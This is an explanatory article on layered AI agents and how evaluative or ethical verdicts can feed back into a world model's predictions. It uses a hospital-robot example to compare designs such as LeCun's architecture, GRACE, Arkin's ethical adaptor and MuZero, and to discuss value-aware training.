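# How an agent's evaluative and ethical layers can retrain its world model

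## Layered agents and the path from judgement back to prediction

A layered agent is an artificial agent that divides decision-making among several stacked parts. At the bottom, perception turns sensor readings or text into an estimate of the current situation. A world model uses that estimate to predict what would happen if the agent took a given action. An evaluator scores the predicted outcome. Some designs add an ethical layer, an evaluator that judges harm, permissibility or duty and can veto a plan or lower its ranking. Action selection then chooses from the remaining plans.

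Information in such an agent mostly travels upwards, from prediction to judgement. *NAEL* (2025), a design for an agent that reasons about ethics, follows this order. Its perception layer models the environment and passes an interpretation of the situation to an ethical reasoning layer, which excludes any action that violates the agent's principles or is likely enough to do so. That likelihood has to come from a forecast, so if the forecast is wrong, the ethical layer can misjudge an action even when its principles are sound.

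Information can also travel downwards. A verdict on an outcome may change what the world model learns, and so what it predicts next time. Downward feedback means any route by which an evaluator's output has this effect. It creates a closed loop in which predictions shape evaluations, which in turn shape later predictions.

The term "world model" has different meanings in different research communities, according to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of more than 400 works. In the broad sense used here, it is the part of an agent that predicts what will happen, given what the agent has observed and what it might do. In a robot, that part may be a separate neural network, but in an agent built on a language model it often isn't a separate component. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes such an agent's knowledge of its domain as implicit in the model's weights and partly unreliable,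 and its causal model as largely absent. Layers can therefore be defined by their function, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which describes a long stack of them, states that they need not be separate components.

### A robot with two routes

Imagine a hospital robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. It can take a fast corridor, worth +1 if the way is clear and −4 if a person steps out in front of it, or a slow route that is always worth 0.6. A person steps out on 10% of trips. On average, then, the corridor is worth

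0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5,

and the slow route is better by 0.1 a trip.

The robot has no access to the true 10%, so its evaluator uses the world model's forecast, p, to compute the corridor's value as 1 − 5p. This value exceeds 0.6 whenever p is below 8%.

| Forecast that a person steps out | Computed value of the corridor | Route chosen | True average value of that route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 | corridor | 0.5 |
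| 10% | 0.5 | slow | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | slow | 0.6 |

The evaluator is the same in every row. With a forecast of 5%, the robot chooses badly even though its scores are sound. An ethical layer that limits the risk to passers-by would not fix this, because it would use the same 5% forecast.

### LeCun's architecture: a fixed cost and a learning model

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a detailed layered design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He divided an agent into six modules: perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor that proposes actions, a short-term memory, and a configurator that adjusts the others for the task at hand. The work is a position paper and does not report on an implemented system. LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at a startup, AMI, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

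When the agent deliberates, perception estimates the current state and the actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow from that sequence. The cost module gives each predicted state a number for the agent's "discomfort" (lower is better, the reverse of the robot's points) and adds up the numbers. The actor revises the sequence until it can't lower the total any further. The agent then performs the first action and starts again. After every action, the memory stores the states and their costs.

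The cost has two parts, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designer hard-wires. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the things it registers, so it is also the nearest thing in the design to an ethical layer. LeCun insists that it must never learn, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". (Whether a fixed cost keeps its meaning while the model that feeds it goes on learning is a separate matter.)

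TC is the critic, a learned evaluator that estimates the long-run value of a state. To train it, the agent retrieves a past state and a later intrinsic cost from memory, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between that cost and the critic's estimate, ‖IC(s at τ+δ) − TC(s at τ)‖². The hospital robot's critic would learn to rate the turn into the busy corridor poorly before anyone appeared. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, say that culture, norms and other people influence the agent by changing its critic, so in their design moral learning happens there.

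The world model learns from its prediction errors. In the simplest case, it predicts the next state, waits for the next observation, and shifts its prediction towards what perception reports. This training objective, called a prediction loss, measures how well predictions match observations, whether the outcome is good or bad, so an empty corridor and a near-collision count equally. LeCun proposes that the model compare compressed codes of the situation instead of raw images. An encoder that gave every situation the same code would make prediction perfect but useless, so the loss includes further terms that push the codes to stay informative. Dawid and LeCun argue for relying on prediction because they estimate that one sample of observation can supply millions of bits to learn from, while an occasional reward supplies only a few.

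In the account so far, the evaluator does not train the world model. But every module in the design is differentiable, so the agent can compute how a small change anywhere upstream would alter the cost, and LeCun writes that this gradient can flow back through the world model "for planning, reasoning, and learning". In planning, the agent holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts only its actions. It is less clear what learning adjusts. If the cost gradient also changes the parameters, the model no longer learns from observation alone. In the discussion beneath an online analysis, *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, one participant drew roughly this conclusion from LeCun's diagram. Dawid and LeCun write that the world model may learn "primarily" by self-supervised prediction, which does not rule out other training signals.

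### The Autonomous Cognitive Entity: ethics at the top

*Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (Shapiro, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent with six layers. From top to bottom, they handle moral reasoning, strategy, self-knowledge, planning, task-switching, and physical or digital action. The top layer, called the Aspirational Layer, uses language models to interpret a written constitution whose general principles are to reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding. It has read-only access to the layers below. It sends missions, moral judgements and ethical reasoning to the second layer, Global Strategy. From there they shape all the lower layers, and reports of success and failure come back up.

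Global Strategy's position matters for the loop because moral judgements arrive at the same layer that works out what the agent's surroundings are like. In the example of a household robot called Jeeves, this layer assembles a picture of the home's layout, its sounds and the moods of the people in it. If the judgements and the picture are both text, a language model will condition on both, and a judgement could alter the description of the home without changing any weights.

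The layer below, the Agent Model, stores the agent's memories and its estimate of its own abilities. In a second example, Bob, a video game character, has a record of kitchen fires. This record lowers his estimate of his own cooking ability, so he expects complicated recipes to go badly and avoids them.

Shapiro and colleagues point out that LeCun's design has no module for abstract ethics, only the basic drives of the intrinsic cost. They also acknowledge that nobody had yet implemented their full model. Both proposals are useful for seeing how the layers of an agent might connect, but they provide little evidence about how the agent would behave once its judgements began to retrain its world model.

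### What can change after a bad outcome

Suppose the robot forecasts a 5% chance that someone will step out on any trip down the corridor. It keeps taking the corridor, and people step out on 10% of trips. At least one of several things should then change.

The robot could change its plan to the slow route without changing its forecast or scores. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a design that works this way. The design's top layer rejects plans that break ethical constraints, such as a route through a bathroom with the cameras on, and computes a new plan when a guarantee in a lower layer fails.

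The agent could change its evaluator. If an impending collision now scores −8 instead of −4, the corridor's value at a 5% forecast falls from 0.75 to 0.55, and the slow route scores higher. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) gives an example of this kind of repair. GRACE separates its moral module from its decision-making module. When an agent does nothing about a foreseeable harm, a moral advisor responds that it should have reported the risk, and the moral module adds a rule to that effect.

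Or the agent could change its world model, raising the forecast to 10%. In *Agentic Design Patterns* (2026), a learning subsystem that surrounds the rest of the agent sends "Knowledge Updates" back to the world model at the core, alongside updates to strategy.

Each repair puts the robot on the slow route the next morning, so an observer could not yet tell the repairs apart. Suppose building work then lowers the slow route's value to 0.52. The robot with the harsher score and the old forecast computes 0.55 for the corridor and returns to it, although people still step out on 10% of trips. The robot with the corrected forecast computes 0.5 for the corridor and stays on the slow route. Correcting the forecast is the only repair that counts as downward feedback in the sense defined above, and only if a verdict contributed to it. Correcting the world model only from a count of people in the corridor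 is ordinary prediction.

### The routes down

An evaluator's output can reach the world model by four routes:

- **The training loss.** The designer makes some prediction errors count for more than others, according to what they cost.
- **The choice of experience.** The evaluator steers the agent towards some situations and away from others, and the model learns from the ones the agent meets.
- **Direct pressure on beliefs.** Training moves the forecast itself towards outcomes that score well.
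- **Stored memory.** The agent records verdicts and lessons after one episode and reads them back when it makes predictions in the next.

LeCun's paper already contains early forms of most of these. He suggests giving the world model extra outputs, trained to predict variables that the designer knows are relevant to the task, so that the loss includes a judgement of relevance. He also allows the intrinsic cost to include curiosity, so that the agent seeks out a wider range of situations for the model to learn from. The memory stores states with their costs, and Dawid and LeCun say the world model can use this record when it predicts. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* also includes a feedback loop that updates the agent's representations and memories from outcomes, within set bounds.

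A cost gradient that reached the world model's parameters unopposed would put direct pressure on beliefs, although LeCun does not propose such pressure. Cutting the robot's forecast from 10% to 2% raises the corridor's computed value from 0.5 to 0.9 without making the corridor any safer.

### Why a designer would want the loop

The evaluator can help the world model select what to learn, although training the model on observations alone would seem safer given that hazard. No model can learn everything. LeCun counts limited representational power and limited training data among the reasons a world model will be inaccurate, and most of what a sensor records is irrelevant to any decision. In Meta AI's example, a driver has to anticipate the other cars but can ignore the individual leaves on the trees beside the road. LeCun also cites evidence that people plan with simplified representations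 that leave out irrelevant detail. A prediction loss contains no information about which details are irrelevant, but the evaluator provides some because it measures how bad each mistake is.

Suppose the robot's prediction loss is squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if a person stepped out and 0 if not. A perfect forecast of 10% has an average loss of 0.09, a forecast of 5% has a loss of 0.0925, and a forecast of 20% has a loss of 0.10. If a limited model can forecast only 5% or 20%, minimising prediction loss selects 5%. But a forecast of 5% sends the robot down the corridor and wastes 0.1 per trip, while a forecast of 20% wastes nothing. This decision depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 8%, a threshold set entirely by the evaluator's scores.

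The advantage lasts only while the stakes stay the same. If the slow route's score drops to 0.3, the threshold for choosing it moves to 14%. The robot that forecasts 20% still takes the slow route and gets 0.3, when the corridor would have given it 0.5. The robot that forecasts 5% correctly takes the corridor. Dawid and LeCun want a world model's representations to be task-agnostic, and one good reason is that a forecast adjusted to suit one set of scores can be a poor one for the next.

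## Deciding whether the prediction or the judgement was wrong

Before an agent uses a verdict to correct its world model, it has to establish that the world model was at fault. A disappointing result can come from a bad forecast, a bad evaluation of a good forecast, or errors in both. An agent that corrects the wrong part may end up valuing its usual options correctly while forecasting less accurately than it could have.

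### Splitting the error into two terms

Suppose the hospital robot now forecasts that a person will step out on 2% of trips down the corridor. Its evaluator computes a value of 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.9. People actually step out on 10% of trips. The hospital also reviews some near-collisions and decides that such an incident should have scored −6 all along, and not −4. With the true frequency and the correct score, the corridor is worth

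0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−6) = 0.3.

The robot has overestimated the corridor by 0.6. To divide up the blame, let M be the model's forecast and T the truth, let U be the robot's evaluator and U* the correct one, and let E stand for the average score. Then

E_M[U] − E_T[U*] = (E_M[U] − E_T[U]) + (E_T[U] − E_T[U*]).

The first bracket measures the world model's share of the error, because it replaces the forecast with the truth and keeps the robot's evaluator. The second measures the evaluator's share, because it keeps the truth and replaces the evaluator. For the robot, the world model's share is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the evaluator's share is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

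If the robot attributes the whole error to its world model, it keeps the old scores and looks for the incident probability that gives the corridor a value of 0.3. Solving 1 − 5p = 0.3 gives 14%, which is above the true 10%. If it attributes the whole error to its evaluator, it keeps the 2% forecast and needs an incident score of −34.

| Where the robot puts the blame | Forecast | Score for an incident | Computed value of the corridor |
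|---|---|---|---|
| All on the world model | 14% | −4 | 0.3 |
| All on the evaluator | 2% | −34 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 on the model, 0.2 on the evaluator | 10% | −6 | 0.3 |

All three robots take the slow route, worth 0.6, and their choices differ only when conditions change. Suppose the hospital fits soft bumpers and the designer resets the incident score to −2. The corridor is now worth 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the robot should use it, but the robot with the 14% forecast computes 0.58 and stays on the slow route. Suppose instead that people step out on only 2% of trips at night. The corridor is then worth 0.86, but the robot with the −34 score computes 0.3 and stays on the slow route.

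The size of each share depends on whether the designer corrects the evaluator or the model first. If the evaluator is corrected first, while the forecast is still 2%, the corridor's value drops only from 0.9 to 0.86. The evaluator's share is then 0.04, and the model's is 0.56. A harsher score for an event has little effect when the event's predicted probability is so low. An engineer who tests an evaluator only on the model's own predictions may therefore miss most of what is wrong with it.

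Two faults can also cancel. A robot that started with a forecast of 14% and a score of −4 would have a model term of −0.2 and an evaluator term of +0.2. Its total error would be zero, so an agent that learned only from the total would correct neither fault.

### How little one bad outcome proves

A single incident is weak evidence against a forecast. If a robot forecasts a 2% chance per trip that someone will step out in front of it, and someone does, that incident is five times as likely at a true rate of 10% as at 2%. But if the robot had considered 2% nine times as plausible as 10%, it should still favour 2%, by nine to five. Even if 2% is correct, the chance of at least one incident in twenty trips is about one in three. Ten incidents in a hundred trips would be strong evidence against the forecast, because the chance of that many at a rate of 2% is below one in ten thousand.

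Whether the incident scores −4 or −6, it is still one trip out of however many the robot has made, so a harsher verdict doesn't change the estimated frequency. Some training methods give more weight to prediction errors that affect value, but the weight reflects how much an error matters and adds no evidence about how often people step out.

Human learning follows a similar order in the learning cycle of the educational theorist David Kolb, which *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023) draws on. A person has an experience, evaluates it, forms a general concept from the evaluation, and then tests the concept in new experience. A robot that stopped after the third step could form the concept "this corridor is dangerous" from one bad morning.

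### Why scores alone cannot separate the terms

More average scores would not show whether the prediction or the judgement was wrong. The corridor's average is 0.3 for any forecast p and incident score h that satisfy p(1 − h) = 0.7, so the average determines the product but not p or h separately. Scores for individual trips would help in this small example, because each trip scores either +1 or −6 and the robot could count incidents by counting the low scores. But the robot would then be using the score to identify the outcome, which it can't do once different outcomes share the same score.

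Inferring what people want poses a closely analogous problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a person's behaviour as the product of two hidden parts: a reward function, which represents the person's preferences, and a planner, which turns those preferences into actions, including mistaken ones. Very different pairs produce the same behaviour. One pair is a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing whatever the person does. Another is a planner that always picks the worst option, with the person's preferences reversed. The paper shows that these absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour, so an observer can't rule them out by preferring the simplest explanation. The observer also needs assumptions about the person that can't be inferred from the behaviour.

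Someone who watched the hospital robot enter the corridor would have the same difficulty. The robot might forecast a 5% chance of an incident and score an incident at −4, which makes the corridor worth 0.75. It might instead forecast a 10% chance and score an incident at −2, which makes the corridor worth 0.7, and it would still go in.

The analogy is imperfect because an engineer can open the robot and read its forecast and its scores separately. But this shows what the robot computes, and fault depends on what it should have computed. Someone can check the forecast by standing in the corridor and counting. Counting can't show whether a near-collision deserves −4 or −6, so checking the evaluator's term requires a judgement from outside the robot. An agent therefore needs both kinds of evidence, kept separate, to assign fault reliably.

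### Arkin's ethical adaptor

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe an ethical layer for armed military robots that responds directly to a failed forecast. Before the robot fires, a component called the ethical governor checks the action against rules from the laws of war, and a "collateral damage estimator" predicts the harm to bystanders and buildings. Afterwards the robot assesses the damage, with help from people on the ground. If the observed harm exceeds the predicted harm by more than a set threshold, a second component, the ethical adaptor, raises a number called guilt. (The name refers only to this number, and Arkin and colleagues do not suggest that the robot feels anything.)

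In one simulated mission, an unmanned rotorcraft drops a guided bomb after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive structural damage. The bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a civilian building. The adaptor multiplies each kind of harm by a weight and scales the sum by 0.75, a factor for a mission of medium military importance:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

The 1 is the weight for each noncombatant death, and the 50 and 25 are weights for casualties and structural damage beyond what the target's importance allowed. Arkin and colleagues chose all these numbers arbitrarily for a proof of concept. The total crosses the threshold for guided bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The rotorcraft attacks a second target with missiles, again causes more harm than it predicted, and reaches the maximum guilt of 100. The adaptor then disables every weapon until an operator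 overrides it or people review the mission.

The damage estimator serves as this system's world model, and it made the error both times, but the adaptor changes only what the robot may do and leaves the estimator unchanged. The design allows for a review after the mission that could add new prohibitions to the ethical rules, but Arkin and colleagues had not implemented this review. Without further repair, a robot that returned to service would make the same predictions as before.

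The guilt number would also be a poor signal for retraining the estimator. On a mission of high importance, the scaling factor falls to 0.5, so the same strike would add 38.5 instead of 57.75, even though the forecast was just as wrong. Criticism from a human operator raises the number whether or not any forecast failed. These contributions are added together, so one cannot tell from the total which part of the robot was at fault.

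The adaptor's approach is defensible because its restrictions only tighten during a mission, so the robot becomes less destructive even when nobody knows why its predictions failed. The hospital robot could likewise avoid the corridor after an incident until someone had investigated. This would protect people in the corridor without requiring the robot to assign fault, though some deliveries would be slower.

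The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* uses the term "machine guilt" for an internal state that prompts a robot to revise its representations after an error. This would be a form of downward feedback if the robot also revised its predictions. The robot would have to work out which representation was at fault to know what to revise.

### The consequence engine

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot an ethical layer that evaluated actions before the robot took them. It used a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicted what would happen to the robot and to others nearby if the robot took each of about thirty possible actions. The engine ran twice a second and simulated ten seconds ahead. In an illustrative version of the scoring, each outcome gets a danger rating from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot's choice makes no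 difference to a person's safety, it takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that leaves the person in the least danger, even at some risk to itself.

The researchers marked out a virtual hole in an arena and used a second robot, which could not detect the hole, as a stand-in for a person. The ethical robot avoided the hole on every run when it was alone, and it intercepted the second robot every time that robot headed for the hole. The third trial added another robot in equal danger. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that over 33 runs of this trial the ethical robot saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14.

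Those 14 failures are a useful test of the split between prediction and judgement. The robot correctly predicted that both others would fall in, and it rated both falls as bad. But it kept switching between the two others, and Winfield attributes the failures to the time it lost "dithering". At first sight, the fault was in how the robot selected its actions, not in the prediction or the judgement. The world model may also have predicted the robot's own behaviour poorly, because the engine simulated a rescue on the assumption that the robot would go through with it, when the robot was liable to change course half a second later.

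*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a later version that dealt with switching in the selection step. The ethical layer imposed its favoured action only if that action scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. Four experiments used the same code and two humanoid robots, one again standing in for a person. The ethical robot avoided a dangerous spot when nothing else was at stake, went there when ordered to, approached it to stop the "human" from reaching it, and put off an order when the "human" was in danger.

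Neither system learned from its trials. In the 2014 experiment, the researchers programmed the world model into the simulator, so the robot could not respond to changes in its environment. In the 2017 experiment, they wrote assumptions into the simulation module by hand, such as that the human walks in a straight line and stops within half a metre of the robot. If a person had swerved, the simulation would have kept predicting a straight line. The trials show that a fixed ethical layer can act well on good forecasts, but they did not test how its verdicts would affect a model that learns.

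However, the designs would make the fault easier to find. The 2017 version kept the simulation and evaluation modules separate, and an overhead system tracked both robots 30 times a second. An engineer could compare the robots' predicted final positions with their actual ones without looking at the evaluation scores. Learning from that comparison is feasible. Winfield and colleagues cite an earlier four-legged robot that relearned its own body shape after damage and recovered its ability to move. It corrected its model from observations of its own movement, without any ethical verdict.

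### GRACE

Of these designs, only GRACE includes an explicit step for assigning fault. Its moral module determines which kinds of action are permissible, its decision-making module selects among them, and the Guard blocks actions of any other kind. When the moral advisor objects to something the agent did, it specifies the action, the kind of action it expected, and the reason. The moral module then checks what it had permitted at the time. If its permissions were wrong, it revises its rules. If they were right, the decision-making module selected a forbidden action and the Guard failed to stop it, so the moral module notifies both.

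*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* illustrates this with an AI therapist. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. The moral module has a rule that protects private information, including the patient's location, so it does not permit a report, and the therapist does nothing. After the advisor objects, the module adds a rule that foreseeable harm must be reported and ranks it above privacy. If the module had permitted a report but the therapist had dialled a number that was not an emergency line, the rules would have been sound, and the fault would have been in the choice of action and the check on it.

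This procedure does not treat a bad forecast as a separate kind of error. Suppose the hospital robot has a rule against routes where an incident is foreseeable, meaning more than 5% likely. It forecasts a 2% chance of an incident in the corridor, so it permits that route. Someone steps out, and the advisor objects that this was foreseeable. The permission was wrong, so by GRACE's test the fault lies in the rules, and the moral module might add a ban on the corridor. But the error was in the forecast, not the rule, and the forecast would stay at 2% for every other decision that used it.

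GRACE wraps around an existing agent without modifying it, so the procedure would not change a world model inside that agent. The decision-making module can receive the advisor's feedback, but the design does not specify what the module should do with it. Researchers have built two proof-of-concept versions of GRACE and are developing a full implementation. They plan to test how reliably the agent follows its rules and how well it takes advice from real people.

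### When uncertainty stands in for danger

An agent might try to avoid the problem by staying away from places where its world model's predictions are uncertain. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested this idea in a simulated 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot sensed distances with a 32-beam laser scanner (lidar) and could not observe everything relevant. Its planner considered 50 possible action sequences at a time and scored each by the predicted distance to the goal plus a penalty for risk.

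Wang first changed the world model and kept the planner the same, training four kinds of model on the same 200 episodes. Three of them led to statistically equivalent performance, even though one had half the prediction error of another. The fourth, which combined several networks, predicted better than the least accurate model, but the agent collided in 38% of episodes when using it, compared with 14% when using the less accurate one.

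Then Wang kept the world model and planner fixed and changed only the risk penalty, with 200 episodes for each setting:

| Risk signal | Collisions, no penalty | Collisions, moderate penalty | Collisions, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past outcomes | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Shortest lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

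Penalising uncertainty made the robot less safe. Wang explains that the penalty pushed the robot towards predictable places, which in narrow passages could be close to obstacles. The correlation between uncertainty and closeness to a collision was only about 0.11. In the hospital corridor, for example, the robot could be almost certain after a thousand trips that people step out 10% of the time, so its uncertainty would be low where the risk is high.

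The collision predictor is the most relevant alternative because it learned from outcomes. It was a small neural network, trained on records of how earlier episodes had ended, that estimated the chance of a collision from the robot's state and action. It cut collisions by nearly half without retraining the world model. In the two-term split, Wang improved the judgement of danger and left the prediction of movement unchanged.

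Replacing one component while holding the other constant is an experimental version of the two brackets in the equation, and it can locate a fault that scores alone would not reveal. But the experiment cannot rule out that a much better forecast would have prevented the collisions, because all four world models learned from the same limited data and none was close to perfect.

The lidar result also needs some caution, because a collision is by definition a matter of distance, which gives a distance signal a large advantage. Wang presents the signal as feedback from the world, but the planner applied it to predicted distances along each possible path, so it still relied on a forecast. Wang limits the findings to settings where the agent can't see everything and where costs jump suddenly, as they do in a crash. In simpler, fully observable settings, uncertainty penalties work more as intended.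 For the harder settings, Wang recommends comparing any proposed risk signal with recorded outcomes before deployment and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3.

### Should the evaluator be able to change?

Collisions are easy to record, so a learned predictor can improve its estimate of how likely they are. But if the designer misjudged how bad they are, a fixed evaluator will keep the mistake. Some machine ethics researchers would therefore let an agent revise its evaluator by reasoning, a design they call a free agent. A free agent starts with its designer's values, learns a world model, and learns to reason because reasoning helps it reach its goals. From time to time it applies the same reasoning to its values, and the result depends on its previous values and what it knows about the world.

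The main argument for free agents is that designers are fallible. People have changed their minds about moral questions before, and an agent that locks in today's answers would keep any errors in them. An agent that could doubt its own scores might notice that a near-collision frightens patients in a way the designer hadn't considered, and move its score from −4 towards −6. Supporters also expect such an agent to be harder to misuse, since its values would rest on many connected beliefs rather than a single list of instructions that someone could replace.

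But while a count of people in the corridor can correct a forecast, reasoning about values has no equivalent check unless someone decides what will serve as evidence, perhaps human intuitions or the judgements of an ethics committee. Critics object that the design only moves the problem from choosing good values to choosing a process that will find them. It is also unknown whether agents with different starting values would converge. And because the agent uses its knowledge of the world to revise its values, an error in the world model can spread to the evaluator. For example, a robot that wrongly believed near-collisions never upset anyone could decide to score them less harshly.

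A fixed evaluator avoids that route and prevents the uncontrolled drift that LeCun feared from a cost that learns. It also makes fault easier to assign, since only one of the two parts changes. Its safety depends on how the world model learns. If the hospital robot keeps its score of −4 and trains its forecast to match the hospital's overall valuation of 0.3, only the forecast can change, and it will settle at 14%. The evaluator's mistake then becomes a false belief about how often people step out. If the robot instead trains its forecast on a count of people in the corridor, the forecast will settle at 10%, and the corridor's computed value will stay at 0.5. Anyone who compares that value with the hospital's 0.3 will see the remaining gap of 0.2, and the hospital can correct the score.

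## Training the world model on what matters to the evaluator

Many designers let the evaluator help train the world model, because a model that predicts better does not always support better decisions. A count of people would keep the hospital robot's forecast accurate, for example, but the robot may need more information than that to decide well.

### Objective mismatch

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a world model from experience and uses it to find actions that earn reward. Training usually maximises likelihood, the probability that the model gave to what actually happened next, while planning maximises reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this difference "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and measured its effects on two simulated tasks.

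Researchers trained 1,000 world models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. For each model, they compared the likelihood it assigned to data with the reward a planner earned by using it. Planners tended to earn more with models that assigned a higher likelihood to recordings of expert performance. There was no clear trend between reward and likelihood when the data covered the full range of possible situations.

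They also took a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They altered only the last layer, which held about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. This was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how often such models arise by accident, but it does show that a model can score slightly better on prediction loss while being much less useful.

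Theory still gives a good reason to aim for accuracy. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem that sets an upper limit on the error in a plan's estimated reward. The limit depends on the model's prediction error and on how far the plan departs from the behaviour that produced the training data. A perfect model would therefore evaluate familiar plans perfectly. But a model with limited capacity may never become perfect, however much data it has, and an agent has to depart from its old behaviour to improve. The limit also grows with the square of the planning horizon, so it permits large errors in value over long plans even when prediction errors are small.

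As a simple remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples close to an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce. With more data the results became more variable, and performance fell when the examples lay too close to the expert's path, because the model had learned too little about what happens after a small deviation. The method also requires a good path in advance, which an agent usually doesn't have.

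Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that propose remedies and sorted them into four families. One family corrects for training data that came from a different policy or from the model itself. Another treats learning the model and choosing actions as a single problem of probabilistic inference. A third passes gradients through the planner. The fourth and most common family evaluates a model by the values the agent computes with it.

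### Counting errors in value

Let T be the truth and M the model, as before, and let V(s′) be the critic's value for the next state s′. An ordinary prediction loss is

L_pred = −E_T[log M(s′)],

which is low when the model gives a high probability to what happens. A value-aware loss is

L_value = (E_T[V(s′)] − E_M[V(s′)])²,

the squared difference between the expected value of the next state under the truth and under the model. Farahmand and colleagues developed this kind of loss in 2017 and 2018.

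Suppose the corridor is empty on 60% of the robot's trips, empty but with a patient's door open on 30%, and on the other 10% a person steps out. The evaluator scores both kinds of empty corridor at +1 and a person at −4, so the corridor is worth 0.5, as before. The robot has too little capacity for a perfect model and must choose between two imperfect ones. The "door model" gets the doors right but underestimates the danger, while the "danger model" gets the danger right but the doors wrong.

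| | Empty | Empty, door open | Person steps out | Computed value | Value-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Door model | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| Danger model | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The prediction loss selects the door model, whose probabilities are all within 0.05 of the truth. The danger model's prediction loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to something that happens on 30% of trips. The value-aware loss selects the danger model instead. When the slow route is worth 0.6, the door model sends the robot down the corridor, while the danger model correctly keeps it out.

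The value-aware loss penalizes errors in estimated value, but minimizing it can still lead to the wrong decision. In the earlier example, the robot could forecast only a 5% or a 20% chance that someone would step out, and only the 20% forecast led it to the better route. With just two outcomes, worth +1 and −4, the value-aware loss is 25(p − 0.1)², where p is the forecast and 0.1 is the true chance. This is a multiple of the squared error in the forecast, so it selects 5%, as the prediction loss does, and under either loss the robot would take the corridor, which is the worse route.

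*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gave this approach a formal basis. The definition uses a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and a set of value functions (which assign a value to each state). For each pair of a policy and a value function, an agent can use its model to compute the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same result in every state for every pair. In symbols, 𝒯_π v = 𝒯̃_π v for all policies π and value functions v in the sets, where 𝒯_π and 𝒯̃_π stand for this computation under each model.

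Any model that gives a 10% chance of a person is value equivalent to the truth for the robot's current scores, however it divides the other 90% between open and closed doors. Grimm and colleagues prove that training for likelihood can fail to find an equivalent model even when the agent can represent one. The choice between the door model and the danger model is a small example of this.

### Which gradients reach the model in MuZero and Dreamer

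DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known agent trained on value. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its world model, which has three connected networks. The first turns the observations so far into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces a reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts each hidden state's value and a policy, which is the probability of choosing each action.

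To train these networks, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds in the actions that the agent took, for five steps. At each step it adds up three errors:

l = l_reward + l_value + l_policy.

MuZero's training targets are the observed reward, the later outcome, and the actions its search favoured. The loss also penalises large parameters, and its gradient is used to update all three networks. The loss does not require a hidden state to match the true state of the game or to retain enough information to reconstruct the screen.

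In Atari games, the "later outcome" includes the search's own estimate of value several steps ahead. The world model therefore helps produce an evaluation and is then trained on it, so errors in an outdated estimate will carry over into the model.

MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had been given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. It also beat the previous best agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, it still played well when it used its learned model to search for ten seconds a move, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there. These games suit value-based training because their scoring rules never change.

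Dreamer, a family of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains its world model to reconstruct observations and predict rewards. A critic and a policy then learn from sequences the model generates, but in the standard design their gradients do not change the model. Rewards can therefore shape what the model represents, but the critic's estimates of long-run value cannot do so directly.

A MuZero-style hospital robot would be trained to represent an open door only if the door helped it predict reward, value or its own actions. A Dreamer-style robot would learn to represent the door anyway, because it appears in the camera image. But Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that models that reconstruct images may use most of their capacity on irrelevant detail. A large noticeboard, for example, could take up more of the model's capacity than a small figure at the far end of the corridor.

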